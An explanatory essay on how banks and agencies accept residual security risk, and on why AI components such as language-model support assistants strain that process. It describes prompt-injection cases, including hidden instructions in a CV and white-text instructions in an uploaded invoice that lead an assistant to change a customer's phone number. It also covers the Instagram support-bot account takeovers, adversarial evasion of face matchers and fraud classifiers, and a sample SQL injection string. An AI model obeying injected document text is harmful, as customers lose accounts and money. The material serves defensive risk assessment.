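# Acceptable residual risk standards for AI components in security-sensitive customer-facing systems

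## What does it mean to accept a residual security risk?

Residual risk is the risk that remains in a computer system after its owners have applied security controls, the safeguards that make an attack less likely or less harmful. Some risk always remains, because no security review finds every weakness and some known weaknesses have no affordable fix. Risk acceptance is the decision to run the system anyway. An accountable person, the risk owner, records that the organisation will operate the system with a stated residual risk and takes responsibility for the consequences.

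Organisations have long made such decisions about ordinary software, but companies have more recently begun to build AI components into the systems their customers use. An AI component's behaviour comes from a trained model rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Attackers can manipulate these components in ways that nobody yet knows how to rule out, so the decision to go live is more serious than it used to be.

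### Threats, controls and what they leave behind

Much of the vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes its risk guidance for federal agencies but also intends it for private companies. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system. A vulnerability is a weakness that the source of a threat could exploit, whether in code or in an office procedure. Impact is the harm that follows. Likelihood combines the chance that someone tries to exploit a vulnerability with the chance that the attempt does damage, over a stated period such as the next year.

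A bank's telephone helpdesk shows how the terms fit together. The threat is a fraudster who rings up and poses as a customer. The vulnerability is that staff accept a date of birth as proof of identity. Suppose the bank puts the chance of a successful impersonation at 20% a year and the loss at £50,000 (both figures are invented). NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) gives the usual formula for combining them:

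exposure = probability of the event × loss if it happens

That makes the exposure £10,000 a year. The bank then adds a control that requires staff to hang up and ring back on the number they have on file. If this cuts the chance to 2%, the exposure falls to £1,000 a year, which is the residual risk.

The exposure figure is less reliable than it looks. A one-in-a-million chance of losing £1 billion also has an exposure of £1,000, but few banks would treat the two risks alike. This is one reason to plot the chance of exceeding each size of loss instead of multiplying probability and loss into one number. NIST illustrates such a plot with an imaginary organisation that has about a 38% chance of losing $5 million or more each year. The inputs are also uncertain. NIST warns that risk assessments are "often not precise instruments of measurement", and they go out of date as systems and threats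 change.

Attackers also adapt to safeguards, and the 2% estimate covered only fraudsters who had not yet done so. NIST calls this adaptation "threat shifting". An adversary who meets a safeguard may wait, pick an easier target, commit more resources or change method. For example, a fraudster who learns about the call-back may first have the customer's calls redirected to another phone.

The call-back is a preventive control. An alert when one caller asks about several accounts would be a detective control, and reversing a fraudulent payment would be a corrective one. A compensating control is a safeguard an organisation uses in place of a fix or required control it cannot apply. If the bank cannot replace its identity check this year, it might block large transfers for a day after every password reset. This would reduce what a fraudster could gain from the weakness without removing it.

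NIST's *residual risk* glossary entry gives three definitions. Two refer to the risk remaining after security measures or controls. The third refers to the risk that remains after an organisation has documented and carried out its responses, which is wider because buying insurance is a response but not a security control. The narrower sense is more useful when the people at risk are customers, because a bank's insurance policy doesn't stop a stranger from reading a customer's statements.

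### Four ways to treat a risk

An organisation can avoid a risk, reduce it, transfer it or accept it. Avoiding a risk means making sure the harmful event cannot happen, usually by leaving out the feature that would allow it, so the organisation loses that feature's benefits. Reducing a risk means applying controls. Transferring a risk means sharing the consequences with someone else, typically an insurer or a contractor, though NIST notes that some consequences, such as lost customer trust, remain with the organisation.

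Unless an organisation avoids a risk altogether, it must accept whatever remains, whether large or small. A bank that reduces a risk and insures part of the rest, for example, still has some risk left over, and somebody must accept it. Avoiding, reducing, transferring and accepting risk are therefore less distinct alternatives than the usual list suggests.

How much residual risk is acceptable depends on an organization's risk appetite and risk tolerance, which people often confuse. Risk appetite is the broad amount and type of risk that senior leaders will take in pursuit of their goals. Risk tolerance is the specific limit that managers derive from that appetite for a particular service, within the law. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of a retailer whose leaders' appetite is for minimal disruption to any customer-facing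 website. That appetite is too imprecise to check, but the matching tolerance sets a checkable limit by letting regional managers permit outages of up to four hours for no more than 5% of customers.

In another of NIST's examples, a university has no appetite for losing sensitive data. It tolerates the loss or theft of up to 10% of student laptops, but only if it bars sensitive information from them. That restriction limits the harm from each missing laptop, so the university can reasonably accept a failure rate that would be far too high for most security purposes.

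The organisation first compares its exposure with its risk tolerance, and may accept the risk if the exposure falls within that tolerance. If it doesn't, practitioners look for controls or for someone to share the loss. Where neither is enough, NIST describes a negotiation in which the system's owner and more senior managers revisit the tolerance, and they may tighten the security requirements or adjust the limit. They must avoid any risk that they still cannot treat at reasonable cost, even if that means redesigning the service. The negotiation can be justified because a limit written before the system existed may be wrong. But a limit that moves whenever a profitable system exceeds it does not work as a standard, and whether it moves for good reasons depends on who takes part in the negotiation.

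Accepting a risk also differs from ignoring it, although in both cases the same system runs with the same weakness. Someone who accepts a risk has a description of it, a reason for tolerating it and a duty to monitor it, which is the one action NIST still expects after acceptance. Someone who ignores it has none of these, and so has no occasion to reconsider when an attack gets easier or the system gains a new feature. Formal approval procedures exist largely to make people describe, justify and monitor the risks they tolerate. They can't cover weaknesses that nobody has noticed, because an owner can only accept a risk that someone has stated.

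### AI components and the attacks on them

Three kinds of AI component matter most for a bank. A language model takes in text and produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. A face matcher compares two images, such as a selfie and a passport photograph, and scores how likely they are to show the same person. The bank sets the score needed to let the person in. A fraud classifier scores each payment for its resemblance to past fraud, and the bank decides which scores should hold up a payment. A language model can produce any text, including a request for another program to act, so the consequences of a wrong output are harder to list in advance than for the other two, which only produce scores.

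An adversarial example is an input crafted to make a trained model give the wrong output. Small changes to a photograph's pixels might make a face matcher pair it with a stranger's passport. A thief might split a payment into amounts that each keep the fraud score below the threshold. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classes such attacks as evasion.

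Prompt injection is an attack in which text given to a language model makes it act against its operator's instructions. The attacker can type the text (direct injection) or place it in content the model processes, such as a web page or a document (indirect injection). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve it for interview, which the model does. He tells risk owners to treat prompt injection as a residual risk that no product will remove, because current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data.

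Jailbreaking, a related term, usually means getting a model to break its safety rules, for instance by writing something its maker forbids. It overlaps with injection, but a bank has more to fear from injection because its language model often does more than write text. The model can also make tool calls, which are requests in its output that ordinary code carries out, such as "look up the balance of this account". An agent is a system in which a language model makes tool calls, reads the results and makes further calls until it has finished a task. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

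### A bank's support assistant

A retail bank, for example, might want to add an AI support assistant to its app. The assistant would run on a language model from an outside company, the model provider. The bank would be the deployer, because it builds the model into its own product. The assistant would read customers' messages and uploaded documents, look up account data, change contact details and refund small fees.

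Banks already use AI assistants to help customers manage their accounts. Cora, the assistant at NatWest International, helps customers update their address, phone number or email address. NatWest Group's *Being a trusted partner for tomorrow's banking through technology* announces a newer agentic assistant within Cora, built on OpenAI models, for 25,000 customers by the end of the first quarter of 2026. *Trust Bank cuts human support chats by 50% with Gen-AI chatbot* (Prabhudesai, 2026) reports that the Singapore bank's chatbot handles card replacements and deletes payees, and that the bank credits it with halving the number of chats that reach human staff and cutting complaints by about 40%. Starling, a British bank, launched an assistant that also lets customers in difficulty set up gambling blocks or find specialist help without speaking to anyone, according to The Next Web (2026). A bank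 that shelves such a project to avoid the risk gives up benefits of this kind, including some for its customers.

The imagined assistant is customer-facing because the public can send it input. A login screen only partly restricts this, since a fraudster can open an account, steal a password, or, without logging in, write a document that a real customer will upload. The assistant is security-sensitive because it gives access to other people's money and personal data. The bank's risk owner accepts a risk largely on behalf of customers who took no part in the decision to deploy the assistant and may never hear of it, unlike an engineer who accepts a risk to herself by trying out an assistant on her own files.

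David C suggests judging the harm by assuming that a successful injection lets an attacker do anything they could do with direct access to the model's tools. The following list applies this assumption to the bank.

| Ability | Why the bank provides it | What an attacker could want from it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading messages and documents | Customers can explain a problem in their own words and show the paperwork | A way to feed instructions to the model and so reach the other three abilities |
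| Looking up account data | Quick answers about balances and payments | Another customer's address, balance and recent purchases, to sell or to make a scam call convincing |
| Changing contact details | No queue for a routine update | Security codes and fraud alerts that now go to the attacker's phone |
| Refunding small fees | Minor complaints end on the spot | Money, in sums too small to attract notice, many times over |

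The most valuable entry is probably the change of contact details, although it moves no money. Other parts of the bank may send login codes to the phone number on file, so whoever controls that number may soon control the account. The harm would then appear in a system the assistant never touches. An attacker might do this without ever talking to the assistant, by emailing a customer a fake invoice that contains instructions in white text on a white background. The customer then uploads the invoice to ask whether it is genuine.

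Something close to this has already happened at Meta, which had given Instagram an AI support assistant for people who had lost access to their accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reported on a video, circulated on Telegram in late May 2026, in which an attacker asked the assistant to link someone else's account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the code was enough to reset the password. The attacks had begun around 17 April and affected up to 20,225 accounts, according to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts*. Meta calls that figure an upper bound because some resets may have come from the real owners.

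People disagree about what went wrong. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs that support bots are as open to persuasion as human staff. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says instead that the assistant worked as intended, but a bug in separate code kept the system from checking whether the email address belonged to the account. If Meta is right, the attackers did not have to trick the model, and the case is poor evidence of how easily language models can be manipulated. It is better evidence of the risk created by an assistant's abilities, since letting this one start password resets without a working check was enough to lose thousands of accounts, however the attackers phrased their requests. Both Meta and the hackers said that accounts with two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity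 at login, withstood the attack.

The bank can apply this lesson by putting a check behind every ability in the table, but a well-written document may still mislead the model, and the checks may contain bugs. David C concludes that a system may not be a good use for a language model if its security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The bank's risk owner therefore needs criteria for deciding whether the bank may put this assistant into service.

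## How is residual risk accepted in conventional software?

Banks already have criteria like these for ordinary software, and following one flaw through the process shows how they work. Suppose a security tester examines the bank's website before a new release. The site has a branch finder where anyone can type the name of a town. The tester types a name containing a quotation mark and gets a database error, which suggests that the site inserts whatever people type directly into a command in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. She then types a fragment of SQL, and the page lists customers' names and balances instead of branches.

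Security engineers call this SQL injection. The tester records the page, the exact text she typed and the page's response, so a developer can repeat the attack within minutes. The bank must then decide how serious the flaw is and either fix it or find someone with the authority to accept the risk.

### Scoring the flaw

Many organisations rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each one a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US-based non-profit that helps security incident teams, owns the system. The base metrics in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) describe the flaw itself. They cover whether an attacker can reach it over the internet, whether the attack must get round a security mechanism or wait for special conditions, and whether it needs an account or an action by another user. They also cover how much a successful attack would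 harm the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the flawed system and of others that depend on it.

The branch finder does badly on nearly all of these. Anyone on the internet can attack it without an account or another person's help. If the attacker could also alter and delete the records, the flaw would score 9.3, based on a worked example with the same inputs in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*. A score of 9.0 or more is critical, and a score from 7.0 to 8.9 is high.

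Two more groups of metrics adjust the score. The threat metric lowers it if nobody is known to have attacked the flaw or made an attack easy, and the environmental metrics reflect how a particular organisation has set up the software. Software vendors usually publish only a base score, because they don't know how each customer uses the product. A customer who relies on the base score alone is assuming the worst case, in which attackers already have a working exploit, although according to FIRST only 3–5% of catalogued vulnerabilities have known exploits.

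Even a complete CVSS score leaves out the number of customers affected, the money lost and the regulatory consequences, which FIRST treats as outside the system's scope. A leak of ten million customers' balances can therefore score the same as a leak of 200 club members' addresses. The US National Vulnerability Database warns on its *Vulnerability Metrics* page that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." The score helps rank flaws, but the bank still has to work out how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do.

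### Deciding what blocks a release

Because a score doesn't determine whether a development team may ship, some companies set a bug bar in advance. This is a table that assigns a severity to each kind of defect, together with a rule about which severities the team must fix. Microsoft's is the best-known example. Microsoft (2010) described how the person sorting bugs classifies a flaw by what it allows, such as impersonating someone, and adds details such as whether the attacker must log in. They then look up the flaw's severity in the table, which is critical, important, moderate or low.

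Microsoft published its bug bar for Windows, the criteria it uses to rate the severity of security flaws, in September 2018 (BetaNews, *Microsoft publishes Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, 2018). It lists SQL injection as critical for server versions of Windows, according to gHacks' *Microsoft reveals how it determines the severity of security bugs*. Microsoft's table for online services also takes into account how sensitive the exposed data is. In that table, a flaw in how a website unpacks data from an untrusted source is critical if it lets a stranger run code across different customers' systems, and low if it only produces an error page.

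The severity then triggers a rule. 51Sec's *Microsoft Security Development Lifecycle SDL* gives the example of requiring teams to fix every known critical or important vulnerability within a set time. Writing the rule early helps because nobody yet knows whose product it will delay. A manager with a launch next week has a reason to think a newly found flaw is minor, and the table leaves less room for that argument. Some room remains because Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)* allows a critical server flaw to drop to important if the attack depends on a user doing something, and people can disagree about how much a user has to do.

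The risk from the branch finder exceeds any sensible limit, so the release stops. A developer rewrites the query so that the website sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, which keeps the database from treating the text as part of the command. The tester enters the same fragment again, gets no branches, tries some variations and closes the finding. Very little risk remains from this flaw, so nobody needs to sign to accept it.

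### When the bank cannot fix the flaw in time

Suppose instead that the branch finder belongs to an outside supplier, who promises a corrected version in four months. The bank needs to either take the page down or add compensating controls. It might filter out requests that look like SQL and give the branch finder a database account that can read only branch addresses. The restricted account is the better safeguard because it can't read customers' records even if an attacker finds a phrasing that the filter misses.

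CVSS lets the bank reflect such safeguards in the environmental metrics. In one of FIRST's examples, a flaw's score drops from 9.3 (critical) to 7.7 (high) when the vulnerable system is behind a firewall and an intrusion prevention system, which blocks traffic that matches known attacks. FIRST recommends checking that the safeguards work before changing the score, and suggests that managers might sign off the change. But it doesn't specify how much each safeguard should lower the score, so a team under pressure could keep arguing for reductions until the flaw meets the threshold. The bank could not honestly claim the firewall's part of the reduction for the branch finder, because the public has to be able to reach it.

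The bank records the remaining risk in a security exception, which is written permission to run a system that breaks one of the bank's rules. A useful exception describes the flaw, explains why the bank can't fix it yet and lists the compensating controls. It also names an owner, such as the head of digital banking, and sets an expiry date shortly after the supplier's delivery is due. When the exception expires, the owner must show that the flaw is gone or apply again.

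### Authorising a whole system

An exception covers one flaw, but someone also has to decide whether the whole system is fit to run. In US federal agencies, a senior manager called the authorising official makes that decision under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018).

The system's owner first assembles an authorisation package. It contains the security and privacy plans, which describe the controls, and the assessment reports, which give the results of the assessors' tests of those controls. It also contains an executive summary and a plan of action and milestones, which is a schedule for correcting the weaknesses the assessors found. If an agency ran the branch finder, this schedule would list the supplier's new version, the staff and money needed to install it, any intermediate steps and a completion date. It would also include a recommendation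 on whether to finish the work before or after the system goes live.

The authorising official then decides whether the risk is acceptable, after consulting the person responsible for risk across the organisation, because a weakness that looks tolerable in one system may expose others that depend on it. The official may delegate much of the preparation but not the acceptance. A decision to authorise sets out any conditions and an expiry date, and it can list events that would prompt a review. NIST also provides a shorter "authorization to use" for cloud services and other shared systems, in which an official at the customer organisation explicitly accepts the risk of relying on the system.

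After approval, staff monitor the system for changes and keep reassessing its controls. If this monitoring is good enough, the agency can move to ongoing authorisation, which replaces the expiry date with reviews at a set frequency. The official must also review the authorisation immediately if an agreed trigger event occurs. A breach or a failure of the monitoring may require a new authorisation.

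Under the framework, one identifiable official is answerable for the decision and sees all the known weaknesses together. NIST doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk. It leaves that to each organisation's risk tolerance and tells the official to balance security against the organisation's mission, so two conscientious officials could read the same package and reach opposite decisions.

### A stricter rule for card payments

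Companies that handle payment cards have less freedom. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) is meant for every organisation that stores, processes or transmits cardholder data. Card brands and the banks that serve merchants decide who must prove compliance. If the database behind the branch finder also held card numbers, the bank would have to consider PCI DSS.

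PCI DSS accepts a compensating control only where a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint stops the organisation from meeting a requirement. O'Connor and Bloomfield, in *All About INFI*, a presentation for the council, add that neither pleasing customers nor poor planning is a good enough reason. The control must then meet several tests:

- It must match the intent and rigour of the original requirement and give a similar level of defence.
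- It must go beyond what the standard already demands for the item under review. A company that sends administrators' passwords unencrypted can't point to its strict rules on password length, because those rules are compulsory anyway and don't stop anyone from intercepting a password.
- It must deal with any extra risk that comes from missing the requirement.
- It must work now and in future. A company can't use it to excuse a check that it should have done two quarters ago.

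The standard's example resembles the branch finder. A company can't fix a vulnerability in a network interface because the vendor has not yet released an update. It may compensate by separating that part of the network, letting only the necessary devices connect and monitoring all traffic to the interface. The company fills in a worksheet that covers the constraint, the added risk, how it tested the control and how it will maintain it. An assessor reevaluates the control every year. In 2026 the PCI Security Standards Council stressed in *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* that an assessor who helped to design a control cannot also assess it.

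The same guidance distinguishes compensating controls from the "customized approach", which is for organisations that could meet a requirement as written but prefer another method. These organisations must analyse the risk, test their own control and give the evidence to the assessor, who devises further tests. The council recommends this approach only for organisations with mature risk management.

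A federal authorising official can accept a weakness they judge tolerable, but a company that relies on a compensating control must replace the missing defence with a comparable one and convince an assessor that it has done so. The stricter rule suits card data because a merchant's mistake also costs cardholders and the banks that issued their cards. It depends on the council having written down what each requirement is for, since an assessor would otherwise have nothing to compare the substitute with.

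### Where the process goes wrong

Managers who must compare many risks often use a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact in which each cell has a rating, usually a colour. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that these grids can rank risks in the wrong order. To see how, suppose a bank counts a yearly chance of 50% or more as high, and a loss of £1 million or more as high. It colours a risk red if both are high, amber if only one is, and green if neither is. All the figures below are invented.

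| Risk | Chance per year | Loss | Exposure | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund fraud | 65% | £200,000 | £130,000 | Amber |
| Leaked statements | 40% | £700,000 | £280,000 | Green |
| Stolen backup | 10% | £1.3 million | £130,000 | Amber |
| Ransomware | 40% | £20 million | £8 million | Amber |

The leaked statements have more than twice the exposure of the refund fraud or the stolen backup, yet they get the safest colour. Ransomware has about 60 times the exposure of the refund fraud and gets the same colour. In the first three rows, larger losses are less likely. Cox found that when risks follow this pattern, a matrix can be "worse than useless", because it leads to worse decisions than choosing at random. Security risks often follow it, since small frauds are common and huge breaches are rare. Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small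 fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%.

This matters for residual risk because, as Pickering points out in *Risk matrices*, people also use matrices to show that a control has worked, by rating the risk before and after applying it. In the example, cutting the chance of ransomware from 40% to 4% would remove £7.2 million of exposure and leave the colour unchanged, but cutting the chance of a small loss from 50% to 49% would change the colour from amber to green.

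Defenders of matrices reply that critics judge the grid without considering how people use it. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, argues that a matrix helps people in a workshop talk, stay on track and set priorities more consistently, and that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. In a later article, Talbot accepts most of the critics' findings but compares them to laboratory results on a drug, which don't show how patients use it. This is a reasonable defence of the matrix as an aid to discussion, but it does little to justify a rule such as "we accept anything green", which relies on the rating alone.

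*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing risk matrices with fully quantitative assessment, using probability distributions to show how uncertain each estimate is. That would avoid the errors in the table only if the bank has some basis for its probabilities. Cox concludes more mildly that organisations should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements built into them.

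Security exceptions can outlast the reasons for them. For example, a supplier misses its delivery date, nothing bad has happened yet, and the owner signs for another six months. After a few renewals the exception is permanent in practice, although nobody decided that it should be. Companies seldom publish their exception records, so it is hard to know how common this is. The federal rules allow something similar. Once an authorising official accepts a weakness as residual risk, NIST no longer requires an entry for it in the plan of action and milestones, so there may be no deadline for fixing it. Under ongoing authorisation, the system's authorisation may have no expiry date either.

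Under NIST's safeguards against this, the accepted weakness stays in the assessment reports, and staff must watch for changes that would make it more dangerous. Renewal can also be reasonable. If the restricted database account has made the flaw in the branch finder harmless, replacing the page may waste money. Renewal becomes a problem when the owner copies last year's form without checking that the account is still restricted. PCI DSS handles this better because an assessor evaluates compensating controls every year, though its criteria don't limit how many years they may stay in place.

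### Five assumptions behind the process

Better forms and stricter expiry dates could correct many of these failings. The process also depends on five assumptions about software, and a false assumption would be harder to fix. The assumptions hold well for the branch finder and mostly hold for other conventional software, but it is less clear whether they hold for an AI component.

1. A finding is a specific defect. The tester can point to one query on one page, and the developer knows which lines to change. A bug bar needs this too, because someone must match each finding to a row in the table.

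2. The defect can be reproduced. The same input gives the same result for the tester, the developer and the attacker. CVSS gives its worst rating for attack complexity to flaws where an attacker can expect "repeatable success". Some ordinary flaws work only now and then, for instance when two operations happen to overlap. CVSS has a setting for such conditions, but no place to record how often the attack succeeds.

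3. The defect can be fixed, and a retest can confirm the fix. Compensating controls and exceptions usually cover the period before a repair arrives. Old systems that nobody can update already strain this assumption, and they are a natural source of exceptions that never end.

4. Its severity can be judged from the defect. The CVSS base score describes qualities of a flaw that stay the same wherever the software runs. An organisation can then adjust the score for its own circumstances, but the defect is still the starting point.

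5. The system stays as reviewed. An approval applies to the software that the assessors tested, and monitoring is supposed to catch any later change. NIST warns that changes made by outside providers can be difficult to detect. The bank can manage this for the branch finder by running the supplier's software on its own servers, where it chooses when to install a new version and can test it first.

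## Which assumptions of that process fail for AI components?

The branch finder and the bank's support assistant have a similar weakness, in that either may treat a stranger's text as an instruction from the bank. The developer fixed the branch finder by rewriting one query, but nobody knows how to remove the weakness from the assistant, because a language model handles text differently from a database.

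### How a database keeps commands and data apart

The developer's repair was a parameterised query, in which the command and the visitor's text reach the database separately. In OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software-security non-profit, the example is a program that looks up account balances. An unsafe version of such a program pastes whatever the visitor types into the middle of a command. If the visitor types `tom' or '1'='1`, the database receives this:

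`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'`

The quotation mark after "tom" ends the name early, so the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, every row matches and the database returns everybody's balance.

The safe version puts a placeholder where the name should go:

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?`

PostgreSQL's *Overview* of how programs communicate with that database divides the work into three steps:

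1. Parse. The database reads the command, including the placeholder, and works out which table to search and which column to compare.
2. Bind. It attaches the visitor's text to the placeholder as a value.
3. Execute. It runs the command.

The database fixes the command's structure before it processes the visitor's text, so the text cannot change that structure. The database searches for a customer whose name is literally `tom' or '1'='1` and finds no match. The same protection applies to anything a visitor could type, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

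The technique has gaps. A placeholder can't stand for a table name, column name or sort order, so OWASP tells developers to take these from a fixed list. A developer may also forget to use the technique in one query among hundreds. But each gap is in a particular piece of code that someone can find and correct.

### Why a language model has no equivalent

A language model works on tokens, fragments of text about four characters long on average. When a customer asks about an uploaded invoice, the bank's software joins the bank's instructions, the customer's question and the text of the invoice into one sequence of tokens. The model calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, given the whole sequence, then picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. It produces both replies and tool calls this way, and no earlier step fixes the bank's instructions before the model reads the invoice.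 David C explains that a model has no separate categories of data and instruction, only the "next token".

The model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) points out that a token has the same embedding whether it comes from a trusted or an untrusted source. The model then combines these numbers across the sequence, so the invoice can influence everything that follows it.

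Developers do label the parts of the sequence, and model providers train their models to give the bank's instructions more authority than a document. But the labels are only more tokens in the same sequence. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge who is speaking by how the text sounds rather than by its label. Training can make a model more likely to respect the labels, but it can't guarantee the separation the way a database does.

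A strict separation could also make an assistant less useful. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities and security firms, notes that agents often need to follow instructions they encounter during a task. It adds that false data can do harm even when an agent ignores every instruction in it. For example, an invoice that shows a fraudster's account number may contain no instructions.

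David C suggests treating prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with little authority tricks a program into using its greater authority on their behalf. The assistant can change a customer's phone number, which the fraudster who wrote the invoice can't do. In ordinary software, engineers can often solve this by making the program pass on the requester's identity, so that the next system can check that person's rights.

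A language model can't reliably do this because its output depends on everything it has read. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the only safe assumption at present is that the output carries the labels of all the inputs. Any tool call the assistant makes after reading the invoice would then be treated as coming partly from the fraudster. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable", and advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of waiting for a fix.

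He says only that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy. Pant and colleagues go further and argue that perfect prevention is impossible inside a model that processes trusted and untrusted text together. Part of their proof concerns how well any detector could tell the two apart from the model's internal numbers. If both are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is:

error = ½ × (1 − D)

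D measures how different the numbers for trusted text are from those for untrusted text. It is 0 if the two sets of numbers have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. If D were 0.98, even the best possible detector would be wrong 1% of the time.

It is plausible that D stays below 1 deep inside the model, but the proof assumes this rather than establishing it. The proof also does not cover systems in which separate networks process the two sorts of text, or in which ordinary code outside the model decides whether a tool call goes ahead. The bank's assistant could therefore use a model that is open to injection while ordinary code still enforces a fixed limit on refunds.

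The bank's face matcher and fraud classifier are vulnerable to adversarial examples but not to injected instructions, since they take no instructions. Because both learn from past cases, attackers can look for inputs that those cases didn't prepare the models for. A face matcher may use many thousands of pixel values. If an attacker changes each one by an amount too small to see, always in the direction that raises the score, the changes can add up to a false match. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that attackers repeatedly got past the defences that researchers built into image classifiers.

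### Vassilev's proof about guardrails

If the model can't keep instructions and data apart, the bank might add guardrails, such as filters that block suspicious messages before the model reads them. Apostol Vassilev argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt. Vassilev is a senior scientist at NIST and the first author of its taxonomy of attacks on AI. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026.

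The proof is based on Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that any consistent, finite set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a later version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which is about the length of computer programs.

The proof treats the guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only when it can verify a proof of it. It assumes that prompts can be any length and that computing power is unlimited. It also relies on there being infinitely many forbidden prompts, because an attacker can always lengthen one by adding a harmless sentence at the front. The argument then goes as follows, with illustrative numbers:

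1. Only finitely many programs are a million bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. Infinitely many forbidden prompts are therefore too complicated for any program of that length to print.
2. Suppose the checker could verify this fact about even one such prompt. Someone could then write a search program that goes through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first prompt that the checker confirms is too complicated.
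3. The search program would be short. It needs about 20 bits to store the number one million, plus some fixed code, which might take 50,000 bits.
4. A program of about 50,000 bits would then print a prompt that no program of up to a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the fact, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, which goes further than the steps above justify. The checker can't verify a fact about how complicated a prompt is, but a filter can block the prompt without that fact. For example, a filter that blocked every message would stop every attack, although it would also make the assistant useless. A less formal argument in the same paper supports the conclusion better. Human language offers limitless ways to disguise a request, and a finite list of rules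 will miss some of them.

Real models accept only prompts of limited length, so in principle someone could check them all. Vassilev gives a second theorem for this case and points out that there aren't enough resources on Earth to do the checking. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ messages of just ten words, and a computer that tested a billion of them every second would need more than 10²³ years.

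Even if the bank fully accepts Vassilev's conclusion, it learns only that a bypass exists. The conclusion would be true whether the easiest bypass took an intelligence agency a year to find and revealed one customer's balance, or took a teenager a minute to find and let them take over thousands of accounts. The proof also doesn't help attackers find a bypass.

When NIST announced the result in June 2026, it recommended that defenders give up "one and done" security and instead keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have. Only experiments can show how close a particular system is to that goal.

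Conventional software has such limits too. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that no rulebook with machine-checkable evidence can approve every safe program while rejecting every unsafe one. For example, a program could search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and open a safe only if it finds one. Whether the program is safe depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which was an open problem when the paper appeared in November 2026.

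Simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggested that such cases are rare unless someone constructs them deliberately, as attackers do. Programmers can work within this limit because they don't need to judge every possible program. They can write the branch finder so that its safety is easy to check, but nobody yet knows how to train a language model with this property.

### Testing the five assumptions on the assistant

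Suppose the tester who broke the branch finder now examines the assistant. She uploads an invoice that contains hidden instructions, and in 3 of 20 attempts the assistant changes the phone number on a test account. (These figures are invented.)

The process assumes that a finding is a specific defect, but this assumption fails for AI components. She can show the developers the invoice, but they can't find a faulty line of code, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training. She might also notice that the bank's software changes phone numbers without asking the customer to confirm, which would be an ordinary, specific defect, like the missing check that Meta said caused its Instagram breach.

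The assumption that a defect can be reproduced is weaker for language models. They usually choose each token partly at random, so an attack using the same invoice can succeed once and then fail. Turning off the randomness doesn't solve the problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that changes to the input can still lead the model to take a forbidden action. The tester therefore has to report how often an attack succeeds, not just whether it does. At a success rate of three in 20, an attacker who tries ten times has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. The assumption holds better for the face matcher, which normally gives the same score to the same pair of images.

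The assumption that someone can fix the defect and confirm the fix also fails, and this failure matters most for risk acceptance. The model provider might train the model to resist the tester's invoice, and she could confirm the result, but her retest would not show that the model resists a reworded version. With the branch finder, she knew why the repair would work against every other input. A security exception for the assistant has no natural expiry date, because no supplier has promised a complete repair. The bank can still remove the assistant's ability to change phone numbers or put a check behind it, and a retest can confirm either change.

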